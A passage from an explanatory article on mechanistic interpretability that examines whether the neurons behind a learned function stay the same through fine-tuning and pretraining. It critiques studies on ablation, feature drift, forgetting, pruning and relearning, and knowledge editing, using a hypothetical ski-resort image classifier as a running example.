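Fine-tuning can also change how much a model's performance drops when the same neurons are removed. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* compares the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with versions tuned to follow instructions and versions tuned for medicine. The researchers recorded each model's activations on 100 million tokens from medical papers. They then zeroed the neurons with the highest average activation and measured the models' performance on medical tests.

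Zeroing the top 1% lowered performance by an average of 20% of its original value, and zeroing the top 5% lowered it by 62.6%. The tuned models lost less performance than their base models when the top 1% was zeroed, especially in the Llama family.

The experiment doesn't show that medical training made the models less dependent on these neurons, partly because the researchers chose the top 1% by average output. A neuron that outputs 3 on every word has a higher average than one that outputs 10 only when the text mentions insulin, so the top 1% may contain many neurons with steady output and few specific to medicine.

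It is also unclear from the paper whether the researchers ablated the same neurons in each model or chose new ones for each. If they chose new ones, the comparison would be between different sets of neurons. Without a random baseline, we also can't rule out that the tuned models are harder to damage by any ablation. The models tuned for general instructions were also more robust than the base models, so the effect doesn't seem specific to medical training.

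The medical model's robustness to ablation might reflect better formatting rather than medical knowledge. Before any ablation, the base Llama model gave its answer in a valid format 94.7% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the medical version. If ablation disrupts formatting, a model trained more on the format could keep a higher score without having more medical knowledge. Ablation caused the drop in performance within each model, but the study doesn't establish that fine-tuning made the model less dependent on a particular set of neurons.

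The same study found that fine-tuning hardly changed which neurons were active. The researchers represented each layer as a string, with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. They counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the base model's string into the tuned model's. Relative to the number of neurons, this count was small in every family.

This measure can understate the change because it allows insertions and deletions, which shift the positions being compared. The strings 01010101 and 10101010 differ at all eight positions, yet one deletion and one insertion turn one into the other. Since fine-tuning doesn't reorder neurons, counting the positions that differ would have been a better test. That count would still measure only changes in neurons' activity, not changes in how much the model depends on them.

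#### Damping toxic neurons

A 2024 study of how direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training, reduces toxic language shows how a change in behaviour can come from many neurons at once. The usual explanation was that DPO damps the neurons whose output pushes the model furthest towards toxic text.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* by ablating the most toxic neurons and patching activations, and found it incomplete. They then used a probe to find a direction in the model's activations that indicates toxicity, and measured how far each neuron's change in activation moved the model along it. The damped toxic neurons accounted for only 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from several other groups of neurons, some of which now counteracted toxicity more strongly. Many neurons changed in ways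 that increased toxicity.

If DPO lowers a toxicity score by 10 points, the damped neurons would contribute about 3.2 points of that drop. Other neurons might lower the score by another 12 points, while still others raise it by 5.2. Someone who looked only at the most toxic neurons would miss most of what the training did, and switching those neurons off in the original model wouldn't reproduce the training's effect.

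This study's ablations and patching are causal evidence that damping isn't the whole explanation. The 31.8% figure is a sum of activation changes along a probe's direction, so it isn't causal in the same sense.

A model can also come to depend on existing parts only after alignment training, when it begins to use them for a new behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

### Losing the class

If fine-tuning makes a model forget a class, accuracy on that class is low even before any neurons are ablated, which distinguishes forgetting from the function moving to other neurons. The model may still contain information about the class despite the low accuracy.

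Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, explain forgetting through features, which are patterns such as "snow" that a layer represents as directions in its activations. A feature usually involves many neurons, and a neuron usually takes part in many features. Each feature has a vector $\phi_i$, whose direction and length show how the layer represents it. Its allocated capacity measures how cleanly later layers can read it:

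$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

The sum runs over all the layer's features, including $\phi_i$ itself. Suppose a layer has only two features, snow and sand, each of length 1. If they are at right angles, each has a capacity of 1. If training rotates them until they are 45 degrees apart, each capacity falls to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. This is overlap, and a photograph of a sandy beach now also registers slightly as snow. If the snow vector then shrinks to half its length, which Masip and colleagues call fading, its capacity falls further, to 0.33.

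A feature can also keep its full capacity while later layers stop reading it correctly because they are still tuned to its old direction or strength. Adjusting the later layers can fix this readout misalignment, but it can't recover capacity that an earlier layer has lost.

Masip and colleagues tested these ideas in a small artificial network that represents 80 known features with 20 neurons and learns five tasks in turn. In one version, the tasks shared half of their features, but features useful for one task were mostly useless for the others. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 26%, but accuracy with a linear probe fell by only 12%, so more than half of the apparent forgetting came from the readout.

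In another version, all tasks used the same features in the same way. Accuracy still fell by 21%, although probe accuracy barely fell. The features had grown stronger, and the old readouts, which had been trained on weaker ones, made more errors.

Their analysis also shows that a feature that is never active on the new data receives no gradient, so training doesn't change it. An exception is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. If it shrank an unused feature by 0.01% per step, the feature would lose half its strength in about 7,000 steps. Features that are active on the new data but have a different use there, or none, are at greater risk. If snow often appears in the company's photographs of Christmas markets, training may change the snow feature without preserving its use for recognizing ski resorts.

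#### Learning new classes with a shared output layer

How a network forgets depends partly on its output layer. In task-incremental learning, each group of classes has its own output layer, and the correct one is given with each input. In class-incremental learning, all classes share one output layer, and the network picks from all of them. The travel company's classifier is closer to the class-incremental case.

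When old and new classes share an output layer, every photograph of a new class is also a negative example for the old classes. Under the usual classification loss, the downward push on an old label's score is proportional to the probability the network gives that label. If the network gives a beach photograph a 30% chance of being a ski resort, training on it pushes the ski label's score down thirty times as hard as training on a photograph with a 1% chance. Training also moves the features active on the beach photograph away from the direction that raises the ski label's score.

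Masip and colleagues measured both kinds of learning in a small vision transformer, which classifies images. They trained it on two classes of CIFAR-10 at a time, beginning with dogs and trucks and ending with aeroplanes and ships. They followed its features with a variant of the sparse autoencoder, the tool Munigety used to extract features from GPT-2. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a long learned list, and each direction is a feature. This one had 192 features, of which six could be active at once, and they tracked the five most important for each pair of classes.

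With separate output layers, accuracy on old classes fell while overlap between features stayed largely stable. The features for those classes became weaker, which points to fading. To test whether misalignment caused the drop instead, the researchers built new readouts that matched the changed features. This restored accuracy for the first pair of classes but helped the others very little.

With a shared output layer, the features' strength and their match with the readout fell less sharply, but overlap became a bigger problem. The same kind of network can therefore lose a class in different ways. The researchers report the size of these changes only in charts and call their results preliminary. They didn't ablate any features, so their measurements can't establish which of these changes caused the drop in accuracy.

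#### Putting the old weights back

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found causal evidence that changes to the later layers caused much of the forgetting in image classifiers. They trained several classifiers on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, with a separate output layer for each group. They then reset some layers to their weights from before the second round of training. Resetting the layers closest to the output raised accuracy on the first five classes considerably, and much more than resetting the same number of layers closest to the input.

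The twenty ski neurons are in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, in the part of the network most at risk. The engineer could use this method and restore only those neurons' old incoming and outgoing weights. If the network recognised ski resorts again, changes to those weights would have caused at least part of the loss. If it didn't, the cause could still lie in earlier layers, which now give the twenty neurons different inputs.

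She could also freeze the rest of the network and retrain the output layer on the original ski photographs. If accuracy returned, the layer before the output layer would still contain enough information to recognize ski resorts, though that information might not come from the old twenty neurons.

Fine-tuning can make a network forget some classes more than others. Ramasesh and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two kinds of animal and two kinds of object, then trained it on two new kinds of object. It forgot the old objects more than the animals. But in networks that had first learned only two classes, a second task similar to the first caused less forgetting than a dissimilar one.

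The proposed explanation is that forgetting is worst when the network represents the tasks as moderately similar. Very similar tasks can use the same features in the same way, while training on a very different task barely changes the features the first one uses. The four-class network had learned to represent animals and objects differently, so training on new objects did little harm to its accuracy on animals. A network that distinguishes 365 kinds of scene probably separates ski resorts from hotel lobbies well, so training on photographs of snowy villages may harm its recognition of ski resorts more than training on photographs of lobbies.

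### When features drift

Sparse autoencoders can also reveal changes in networks that haven't forgotten anything. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* took autoencoders trained on the original Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, and applied them to versions of the model fine-tuned on single tasks. The table compares layer 22 of 26 before and after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples.

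| Fine-tuning task | Similarity of activations | Similarity of features |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |

The features look different after fine-tuning even though the activations look almost unchanged, possibly because activation vectors can share a large constant part. Suppose every vector has a constant part of length 10 and an input-dependent part of length 2. If fine-tuning replaced the input-dependent part with something unrelated, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors would still be 100/104, or about 0.96.

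However, feature similarity can exaggerate change. The autoencoders in this study set a feature to zero whenever it falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 1, a drop from 1.05 to 0.95 would switch the feature off. The study doesn't compare fine-tuning with random changes of the same size, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop in similarity comes from these thresholds.

The study also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly disrupts earlier layers, but its feature counts are weak evidence for this. It reports that 30 features switched on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. The researchers counted only the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, and they had found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the counts don't show how many features changed in total at each layer. Measured by feature similarity, safety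 training changed layer 22 much more than layer 7, and it changed layer 7 slightly less than training on mathematics or sentence pairs did.

These results all concern activations. The researchers added directions of change to the original model's activations, but they measured only which features switched on or off, not what the model wrote. So the results don't show that any of the changed features mattered for behaviour.

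In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders trained on base models could reconstruct the activations of chat models about as well as those of the base models, even though individual features had become active in different contexts. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing concepts rather than creating new ones. These autoencoders can only describe a chat model using features learned from its base model, so they could miss a new concept. But if fine-tuning had added many new concepts, they should have reconstructed the chat models' activations noticeably worse.

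The drift is again only a change in activation, but Galichin and colleagues also tested its effect on refusals. They intervened on features from the base models that had come to respond to harmful instructions in the chat models. The interventions gave causal evidence that these features help produce refusals.

We can't tell from this result which neurons the refusals depend on. Suppose a feature's direction is 0.6 of neuron A plus 0.8 of neuron B, and a later layer reads that direction. Ablating A removes 36% of the feature's signal, and ablating B removes 64%. If fine-tuning swapped the two weights and the later layer adjusted to match, the feature would work as before, but ablating A would now remove more of the signal than ablating B.

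## How a function moves between neurons while behaviour stays the same

The travel company's classifier could recognise ski resorts as accurately as before while depending less on the twenty old neurons. A hypothetical network with two neurons shows one way this can happen.

### A role that two neurons come to share

Suppose both neurons receive the same input $h$ and pass it on unchanged. Their outgoing weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$, so the network's output is

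$$y = (w_1 + w_2)h$$

Only the sum of the weights affects the output, so the loss $L$ has the same gradient for both:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = h\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

Plain training therefore changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so $w_1 - w_2$ stays the same. If the weights start at 1 and 0 and fitting the new data requires a sum of 1.2, they end at 1.1 and 0.1, and the first neuron still contributes nearly all of the sum.

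Weight decay breaks this pattern. In its decoupled form, which is common with Adam, each step also multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. The gradients cancel out of the difference, which leaves

$$w_1 - w_2 \;\rightarrow\; (1 - \eta\lambda)(w_1 - w_2)$$

Decay also shrinks the sum, but the loss keeps pulling it back to about 1, so the weights drift from 1 and 0 towards 0.5 and 0.5. The output hardly changes. Setting the first neuron to zero removed the whole output before the drift but removes only half afterwards, so the retention ratio is 0.5. If the network answers correctly whenever its output is above 0.4, ablating the first neuron used to cause an error and no longer does.

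The difference halves every $0.693/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, at which point the weights have gone from 1 and 0 to 0.75 and 0.25.

| Learning rate | Weight decay | Steps to halve the difference | Difference left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 6.9 million | 99.99% |
| 0.0003 | 0.1 | 23,000 | 97% |

The first row is like a cautious fine-tuning run, and the second is more like pretraining. This mechanism would barely move a role during fine-tuning but could spread it out completely during pretraining.

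*Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives the general rule behind the example. If changing weights together in some way leaves the output the same, such as raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ equally, then training in infinitely small steps keeps a corresponding quantity constant. Weight decay makes that quantity shrink exponentially. Momentum, larger steps and randomly sampled training examples can also change it.

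The toy model leaves out most of the complications of real networks. Its two neurons are identical, so a random batch of photographs pushes both weights equally and never changes the difference between them. Real neurons respond differently to each photograph, so the gradient noise from random batches can push one weight up and another down. They also carry different information. When the second neuron is a poor substitute for the first, moving the role to it raises the loss, so the gradient opposes the move.

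The toy example also keeps the incoming weights fixed. If they can change too, weight decay may no longer favour sharing the role between neurons. One neuron with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 has a total squared weight of 2. Two neurons that split the role equally, with all four weights at about 0.71, have the same total, so weight decay does not favour either arrangement. The example therefore shows that a role can move without affecting behaviour, but not that it usually will.

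### Half a million steps of a code model

Wilam looked for this kind of movement in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. He compared 35 versions that its developers saved during pretraining, after 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), all at a learning rate of 0.0003. He studied 169 Python constructs, such as the `for` loop, and expected the neurons behind most of them to stop changing at some point.

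For each construct, he compared every neuron's activation on a word in its grammatical role, such as `for` at the start of a loop, with its activation on the same word in a comment or a string of text. He selected the 5% of neurons with the largest difference, or 7,373 out of 147,456. Two such selections from the same version overlap by only 84%, so he treated a turnover of 16% as noise and counted only the excess as change.

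At certain points in 16 of the constructs, grammar largely determines what comes next, such as the colon after `for x in y`. The model's loss at these points had mostly stopped falling by 84 billion tokens, 4% of the way through training. Wilam ablated the selected neurons and measured how much more the loss rose than when he ablated random sets of the same size. An extra 0.40 nats of loss multiplies the probability of the correct token by 0.67.

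| Model version | Neurons selected at | Median extra loss over random sets (nats) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| 84 billion tokens | 84 billion tokens | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 |
| 2 trillion tokens | 2 trillion tokens | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| 2 trillion tokens | 84 billion tokens | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.42 |

Judging by the medians, the model came to depend more on the currently selected neurons while its behaviour stayed about the same. Alternatively, the selection method may have become better at finding the neurons the model depends on.

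The last row shows the test the engineer needs. Wilam ablated an original set of neurons after another 465,000 training steps and compared the damage with that from ablating random sets. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09), and only 14% of the original neurons were still in the reselected set. He concludes that whichever neurons are in the current set carry the function.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Failing to distinguish a set of neurons from random sets doesn't prove that it is useless, and the interval reaches 0.42 nats, which is larger than the 0.25-nat effect that the neurons selected at 84 billion tokens had at the time. Given these results, the original neurons may have lost their role completely or kept all of it.

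The original neurons still seemed to matter for 4 of the 14 constructs in this comparison. Ablating the original set for each of these did more damage than ablating any of 320 random sets. If the original sets were no different from random ones, this would happen for about one construct in 321. The neurons that stayed in the reselected set may explain these four results, but Wilam didn't ablate them separately from the rest of the original set.

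The comparison with the reselected sets is clearer. Ablating the original set raised the loss by 0.28 nats less than ablating the reselected set (interval 0.11 to 0.77), so by the end of training the model depended more on the reselected neurons. Some of this gap may have arisen because the model came to depend more on the reselected neurons, rather than less on the original ones.

#### Neurons that leave and return

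None of the 169 sets had clearly stopped changing by the end of pretraining. The share of selected neurons that changed between versions 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, beyond the noise, fell from 40% soon after 84 billion tokens to 30% late in training. The last versions had closer neighbours to compare with, which made twelve constructs seem to settle at the same moment. After Wilam corrected this, his test detected 99% of the sudden stops he had added to the data, but none of the gradual ones he placed at 1 trillion tokens or later. Some sets may therefore have been settling slowly near the end.

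Of 18 million departures from a set, 57% ended with the neuron returning to the same set, compared with 17% for other neurons outside the set at the same moment. The median absence was 10,000 steps. In 92.5% of the departures, the neuron's response dropped by more than the noise, so the movement wasn't just neurons hovering around the cut-off. Yet the sets as a whole never returned to an earlier state. Wilam describes a lasting pool of neurons that can serve a construct, from which training keeps drawing a different sample.

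A ski neuron missing from the engineer's new list hasn't necessarily lost its role for good. It may be one of many neurons that could help recognise ski resorts, and it may just not be responding strongly when she looks.

#### Why the neurons might keep changing

Wilam discusses five possible causes and finds the most support for the explanation that many sets of neurons can implement the same function and training moves the model among them. This would explain why neurons return and why a linear probe could still identify the constructs with 99.8% to 99.9% accuracy. Gradient noise could cause the movement, but noise alone should keep moving the weights at a steady pace. In the one layer he measured, the weights moved progressively shorter distances over the same number of steps, as if confined to a shrinking region.

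There is only weak evidence that new learning pushes neurons out of their old roles. The membership of a set changed only slightly more when all the other sets were growing, and neurons that belonged to many sets changed the least. He also found no support for the idea that a neuron leaves a set because its meaning broadens to related constructs.

Weight decay causes the shift in the two-neuron example. Its effect in OpenCoder is hard to judge because the developers didn't publish their setting. With a decay of 0.01, the difference in the example would halve about twice over the whole run. But the weights in the measured layer grew by more than 80% during training, so decay was not the main influence on them. Decay in the example also moves a role in only one direction, so it can't explain why neurons return.

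Wilam had only one training run of one model, so he couldn't separate the effects of the learning rate, the data and the amount left to learn. To find out which of these causes matter, he proposes training one model twice on the same text, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one.

His results also concern pretraining, which can be hundreds of times longer than fine-tuning. He chose the neurons by their response, so a set may change while the few neurons that matter most stay the same. Selecting the top 1% instead of the top 5% gave a similar rate of change, but he still selected them by response rather than by measured damage.

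### Smaller sets that stayed in place

Neurons chosen by their effect on the answer can look more stable. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed how language models learn that "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" rather than "is". They studied Pythia-1B and ten training runs of a smaller model, Pythia-410M. At each saved version, they ranked neurons by a gradient-based estimate of their effect, then looked for the shortest list that passed two tests. Mean-ablating the listed neurons had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb, and copying in their activations from the matching sentence about one "key" had to shift the preference at least halfway.

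By step 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B had learned the rule and got 99.0% of the test pairs right. The list then shrank to 42 neurons at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. Of those 21, 20 were on the list at step 50,000 and 18 at the end of training. The model has about 131,000 neurons, so chance can't explain this overlap.

The direction of the comparison again makes a large difference. The list had 42 neurons at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. All 21 were already on the earlier list, so the overlap is 100% as a share of the later list but only 50% as a share of the earlier one. For the smaller models, Yao and colleagues report a median overlap of 85%. They divided the number of neurons common to all lists after step 8,000 by the length of the shortest list, so the figure doesn't account for neurons that dropped off a longer one.

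They also reselected the neurons at each version of the model instead of ablating neurons from an earlier list in a later version. The results therefore show that neurons stayed on the list, but not how much of their effect they kept. Still, the 18 neurons that stayed are good evidence that a small group can keep contributing to one grammatical rule through more than 100,000 steps.

These findings don't contradict Wilam's, since a few neurons can be stable within a large changing population. It would help to apply both selection methods to the same model and ablate the old set of neurons that each method selected.

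*Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) compared the neurons important for memory of facts in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, with those in OLMo-7B, where every token passes through the same neurons. In OLMoE, a group of about 1% of the neurons became important early and stayed important. In OLMo-7B, the important neurons kept changing. Wilam notes that the top 1% overlapped by no more than 10.2% between versions tens of thousands of training steps apart.

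Ablating the top 1% of MLP neurons reduced how often the correct fact was among the model's ten best guesses by about 35% in OLMoE and 96% in OLMo-7B. OLMo-7B depended more heavily on its top neurons at that point, but they also changed more. Two models that also differ in their training aren't enough to establish a general rule. Still, the result suggests that neurons may not matter later even if ablating them now causes severe damage.

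Some neurons may be stable because what they do is useful in any text. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five models that started from different random weights. They found that between 1% and 5% of neurons were "universal", meaning they had counterparts in the other models that were consistently active on the same inputs. A later paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed such neurons through training. In the later layers, more than 90% of those that were universal at 100,000 steps were still universal at 300,000, while layers 3 to 5 were less stable. These neurons were selected because separate models had all learned the same thing, so the engineer can't infer from them how stable an ordinary ski neuron will be.

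### The same method with different attention heads

In a transformer, attention heads carry information from one word to another, and their roles can change even when the important neurons stay the same. Early in training, two heads in layer 15 of Pythia-1B carried most of the information about the subject's number to the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 was the most important. Yao and colleagues found that many of the important neurons also switched to routes through different heads. None of their models had the same three most important heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

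Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had earlier found the same mixture of stability and change in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, which followed four tasks through the pretraining of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. In the 160-million-weight model, a head that copied the right name into a sentence stopped doing so after about 30 billion tokens. Another head, which helped continue sequences, lost that role near the end of training just as a third head took it over.

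The models followed much the same steps throughout to complete a sentence with a name. First some heads detect the repeated name, then others steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name. Tigges and colleagues ablated the heads in each step in successive versions of the models and found no dramatic shift in how much each step mattered. They also found that larger models tended to have more stable circuits. A description of the steps can therefore stay correct even when different heads come to carry them out.

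Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tested whether heads that lost a role were still necessary. The study looked at induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", they help to predict "B". In three models with about a billion active weights, Xu compared the heads that did this when the behaviour first appeared with those that did it at the end of training. Of all the heads in either group, only about a third were in both.

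In Pythia-1B, ablating three of the early heads soon after they formed lowered accuracy on a repetition test by 10.2 points. By the end of training, their attention had shifted to the first token of the text, and ablating them did no more harm than ablating random heads from the same layers.

In contrast, one OLMoE head's measured preference for the induction pattern fell from 156 times the baseline to 1, but ablating it at the end still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, much more than ablating random heads did. A researcher who looked only at selectivity would have wrongly ruled it out. The head had switched to finding the previous occurrence of the current token, which is another step in the same task.

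Xu's experiment is closer than most to a before-and-after test of necessity, but he studied heads rather than neurons and chose them because they had lost the induction pattern. The results therefore show what can happen to such heads, but not how often a typical necessary head stays necessary.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes a shorter training run, in which a small GPT-2 model trained on one collection of web text for 17,600 steps and then on a similar collection for another 8,000. The same five induction heads passed the selectivity test before and after the switch. The switch resembles continued pretraining more than learning a new task. The result also doesn't show whether the model depended on the five heads as much as before.

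### Representational drift in brains and simple networks

Neuroscientists encountered a version of this puzzle once they could record the same neurons in living animals for weeks. The neurons' responses to an unchanged place, smell or task can shift gradually while the animal behaves as before. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, review the evidence and define drift as change that accumulates instead of returning to its starting point. By that definition, Wilam's sets drift even though many of their individual neurons come back. Researchers have reported drift in rodents, monkeys, songbirds, zebrafish and humans, and it is especially strong in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. But bats on fixed flight routes keep very stable responses, and some face-selective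 neurons in monkeys keep their preferences for months. Drift is common in brains, but stable behaviour doesn't require it.

A linear network shows why stable behaviour leaves so much freedom. It computes its output by multiplying the input first by a matrix $W_1$ and then by a matrix $W_2$. For any matrix $Q$ that has an inverse,

$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)$$

The two sides give the same output for every input, but their hidden neurons have different activations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) use this freedom in *Not all solutions are created equal* to choose weights that make the hidden activations form the shape of an elephant when plotted as points. The network still does its original task perfectly.

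They then show that requiring the smallest possible weights fixes how similar the hidden activations for any two inputs are, but still allows the whole set of activations to rotate. Suppose neuron A alone carries a signal of strength 1. After a 45-degree rotation, A and B each carry 0.71 of it, and the next layer weights each of them by 0.71, so the output is 0.5 + 0.5, or 1. Ablating A now removes half of the output instead of all of it. Requiring small weights or robustness to random weight changes therefore restricts what the layer represents more than which neurons represent it.

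Most real networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, so rotating the activations would usually change the output. These networks therefore have fewer ways to move a function between neurons while keeping behaviour the same. Braun and colleagues found similar principles in simulations of nonlinear networks, but we can't use a proof about linear networks to predict how far the ski neurons will drift.

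Even when a function is free to move between neurons, something has to cause the movement. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) examines a cause that operates even after a network has learned its task. Each example contains some variation that doesn't matter for the task. The network learns to ignore this variation on average, but single examples still change the weights slightly, and these changes add up to a random walk among equally good solutions. In the paper's simulations and calculations, drift was faster when the irrelevant variation was larger or took more forms.

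By this account, the company's photographs of beaches could slowly change which neurons respond to ski resorts without making the classifier worse at recognising either. But the theory assumes that the network has finished learning and that the data stay the same, whereas fine-tuning changes the data. The theory also suggests that extra learning could speed up drift, but van der Veldt and colleagues cite a study in mice in which exploring new environments slowed the drift of responses to a familiar one.

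### Learning rate and training length

How much a role moves depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, but each possible cause depends on them differently. In the two-neuron example, the effect of decay grows with the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If the rate falls steadily to zero during the run, as it often does in fine-tuning, the effect is half as large as it would be at a constant rate.

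Random drift depends more strongly on the learning rate. In Pashakhanloo's theory, its speed rises with the square of the learning rate in some cases and the cube in others. Lowering the rate from OpenCoder's 0.0003 to 0.00001 would therefore slow the drift by a factor of 900 or 27,000. He derived this for simple networks with simple training rules, so the exact factors may not apply to a large model trained with Adam.

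Wilam's measurements allow a rough comparison with fine-tuning under Adam. Over 1,000 steps, the weights in the layer he measured moved by about 0.005 to 0.006 each. Around the 84-billion-token point in training, about 19% of the selected neurons changed over 1,000 steps, beyond what noise would explain. If fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001 moved the weights purely at random, they would need roughly 300,000 steps to move as far, so random drift over 1,000 steps at that rate should be small.

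New data can still reorganise the network much faster if they push the weights in a consistent direction. *Beyond Static Interpretability* found that most of the top fifty weights for a task had changed after fine-tuning. With a low learning rate, we should expect little random drift, but the weights may still change in ways that reduce the loss on the new photographs.

There is little direct evidence about the learning rate's effect in large models. OpenCoder's developers also trained a branch of the model from 1.57 to 1.67 trillion tokens with a falling learning rate. On this branch, the selected neurons changed more slowly for all 169 constructs. But the developers changed the mixture of training data at the same time, so Wilam can't attribute the slowdown to the learning rate.

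The amount of new learning seems to matter, as well as the number of steps. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained an image classifier on a sequence of tasks while still showing it stored examples from earlier ones, a method called replay. Accuracy on the first task stayed high, but the activations for its images became less like the original ones with each new task. Later layers changed faster than early ones, and the twenty ski neurons are in a late layer.

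Si and Qin saw the same pattern in a recurrent network, which processes its input over time, as it learned 18 tasks used in studies of cognition. With replay, accuracy was almost always at least 95%, while the correlation between old and new activity fell to 0.59 over the longest gap. Neither experiment included ablation, so the original neurons may have remained necessary even though their activity had changed. Still, if the travel company keeps training its classifier on new collections, the engineer would be wise to repeat her test after each one, even if accuracy on ski resorts never falls.

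## What this means for removing or preserving a learned feature

The engineer may want to remove the ski-resort label permanently, or keep it working while the travel company trains the classifier on something else. In both cases, her list of twenty neurons describes the network as it was before that training.

### Why a deleted function can come back

Deleting the twenty neurons can make further training more likely to replace them. Training raises the correct label's score more strongly when the network gives that label a lower probability. If the deletion lowers the ski label's probability on a photograph from 0.99 to 0.05, the upward push on its score becomes 95 times as strong. If the company's photographs include labelled ski resorts, training will strengthen whichever remaining neurons help to recognise them. Ablation measures the damage before this training, so it can't show how easily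 other neurons could replace the deleted ones.

The deleted neurons themselves may recover, depending on how she deletes them. The gradient on a neuron's outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's activation. If she sets only the outgoing weights to zero, the neuron still responds to ski resorts, and the next training step can reconnect it. If she also sets its incoming weights and bias to zero, the gradients on its incoming and outgoing weights are both zero, and the neuron stays inactive. Removing the channel from the network is safer still.

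Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, measured how quickly language models recover after neurons are disabled. They took small models trained to find names in text, ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. They then retrained the models on the same task. In DistilBERT, zeroing the weights lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of answers that are correct, from 0.937 to 0.034. Two epochs of retraining raised it to 0.915.

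The experiment is good evidence that retraining can repair severe damage, but weaker evidence about neurons that are necessary for one class. Removing half of a model's neurons is drastic, and the place-name neurons did not always matter more than others. In another model, DistilGPT2, removing a random half lowered the score from 0.443 to 0.219, a larger drop than removing the place-name half caused. DistilGPT2 also recovered from the random removal, but it took about eight epochs.

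During retraining, the representation of place names moved from later layers to earlier ones. The neurons that began responding to place names had often responded to similar words before. Lo and colleagues tracked both pruned and unpruned neurons, so part of the recovery may have occurred in the pruned neurons themselves.

#### Damage that retraining did not repair

*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* ruled out that kind of recovery by holding the removed weights at zero during retraining. Two ResNets that lost their largest 10% of weights stayed near chance on CIFAR-10 even after retraining. However, the paper uses "neurons" to mean single weights, and it measures only overall accuracy. Each of the twenty ski neurons has 4,608 incoming weights, some large and some small, so deleting these neurons is different from removing the largest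 weights in the network.

The researchers acknowledge that removing the largest weights may have taken away too much of the network's capacity. Another possible cause is the scale factors in ResNets, which multiply each channel's normalised output. These typically start at 1, while most other weights are far smaller. They make up about 0.04% of the weights in ResNet-18 and 0.11% in ResNet-50, close to the narrow band around the top 0.1% where the lasting damage occurred. A scale factor held at zero stops its channel from passing on information, however long the network trains. It isn't clear whether the ranking included these factors, but LeNet, an older design without them, stayed above chance.

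The size of the lasting damage is also uncertain. The abstract gives a figure of 10–20% below the baseline, which doesn't match the near-chance results for the ResNets, and the paper reports no variation between runs. This experiment isn't good evidence that deleting the right few neurons permanently removes an ability.

### How well do edits survive?

Knowledge editing changes some of a language model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. For example, an edit might make the model complete "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Apple". Edits are a useful test of whether a deliberate change survives fine-tuning, because researchers know which weights they changed and can ask the question again afterward.

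*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. The table shows how often three models gave the new answer after 100 edits with MEMIT, a method that spreads each change over several layers. The fine-tuning data were commonsense questions unrelated to the edits.

| Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | After training low-rank adapters (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) |
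|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.1 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| GPT2-XL | 80.0 | 58.4 | 81.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.0 | 76.3 | 22.7 |

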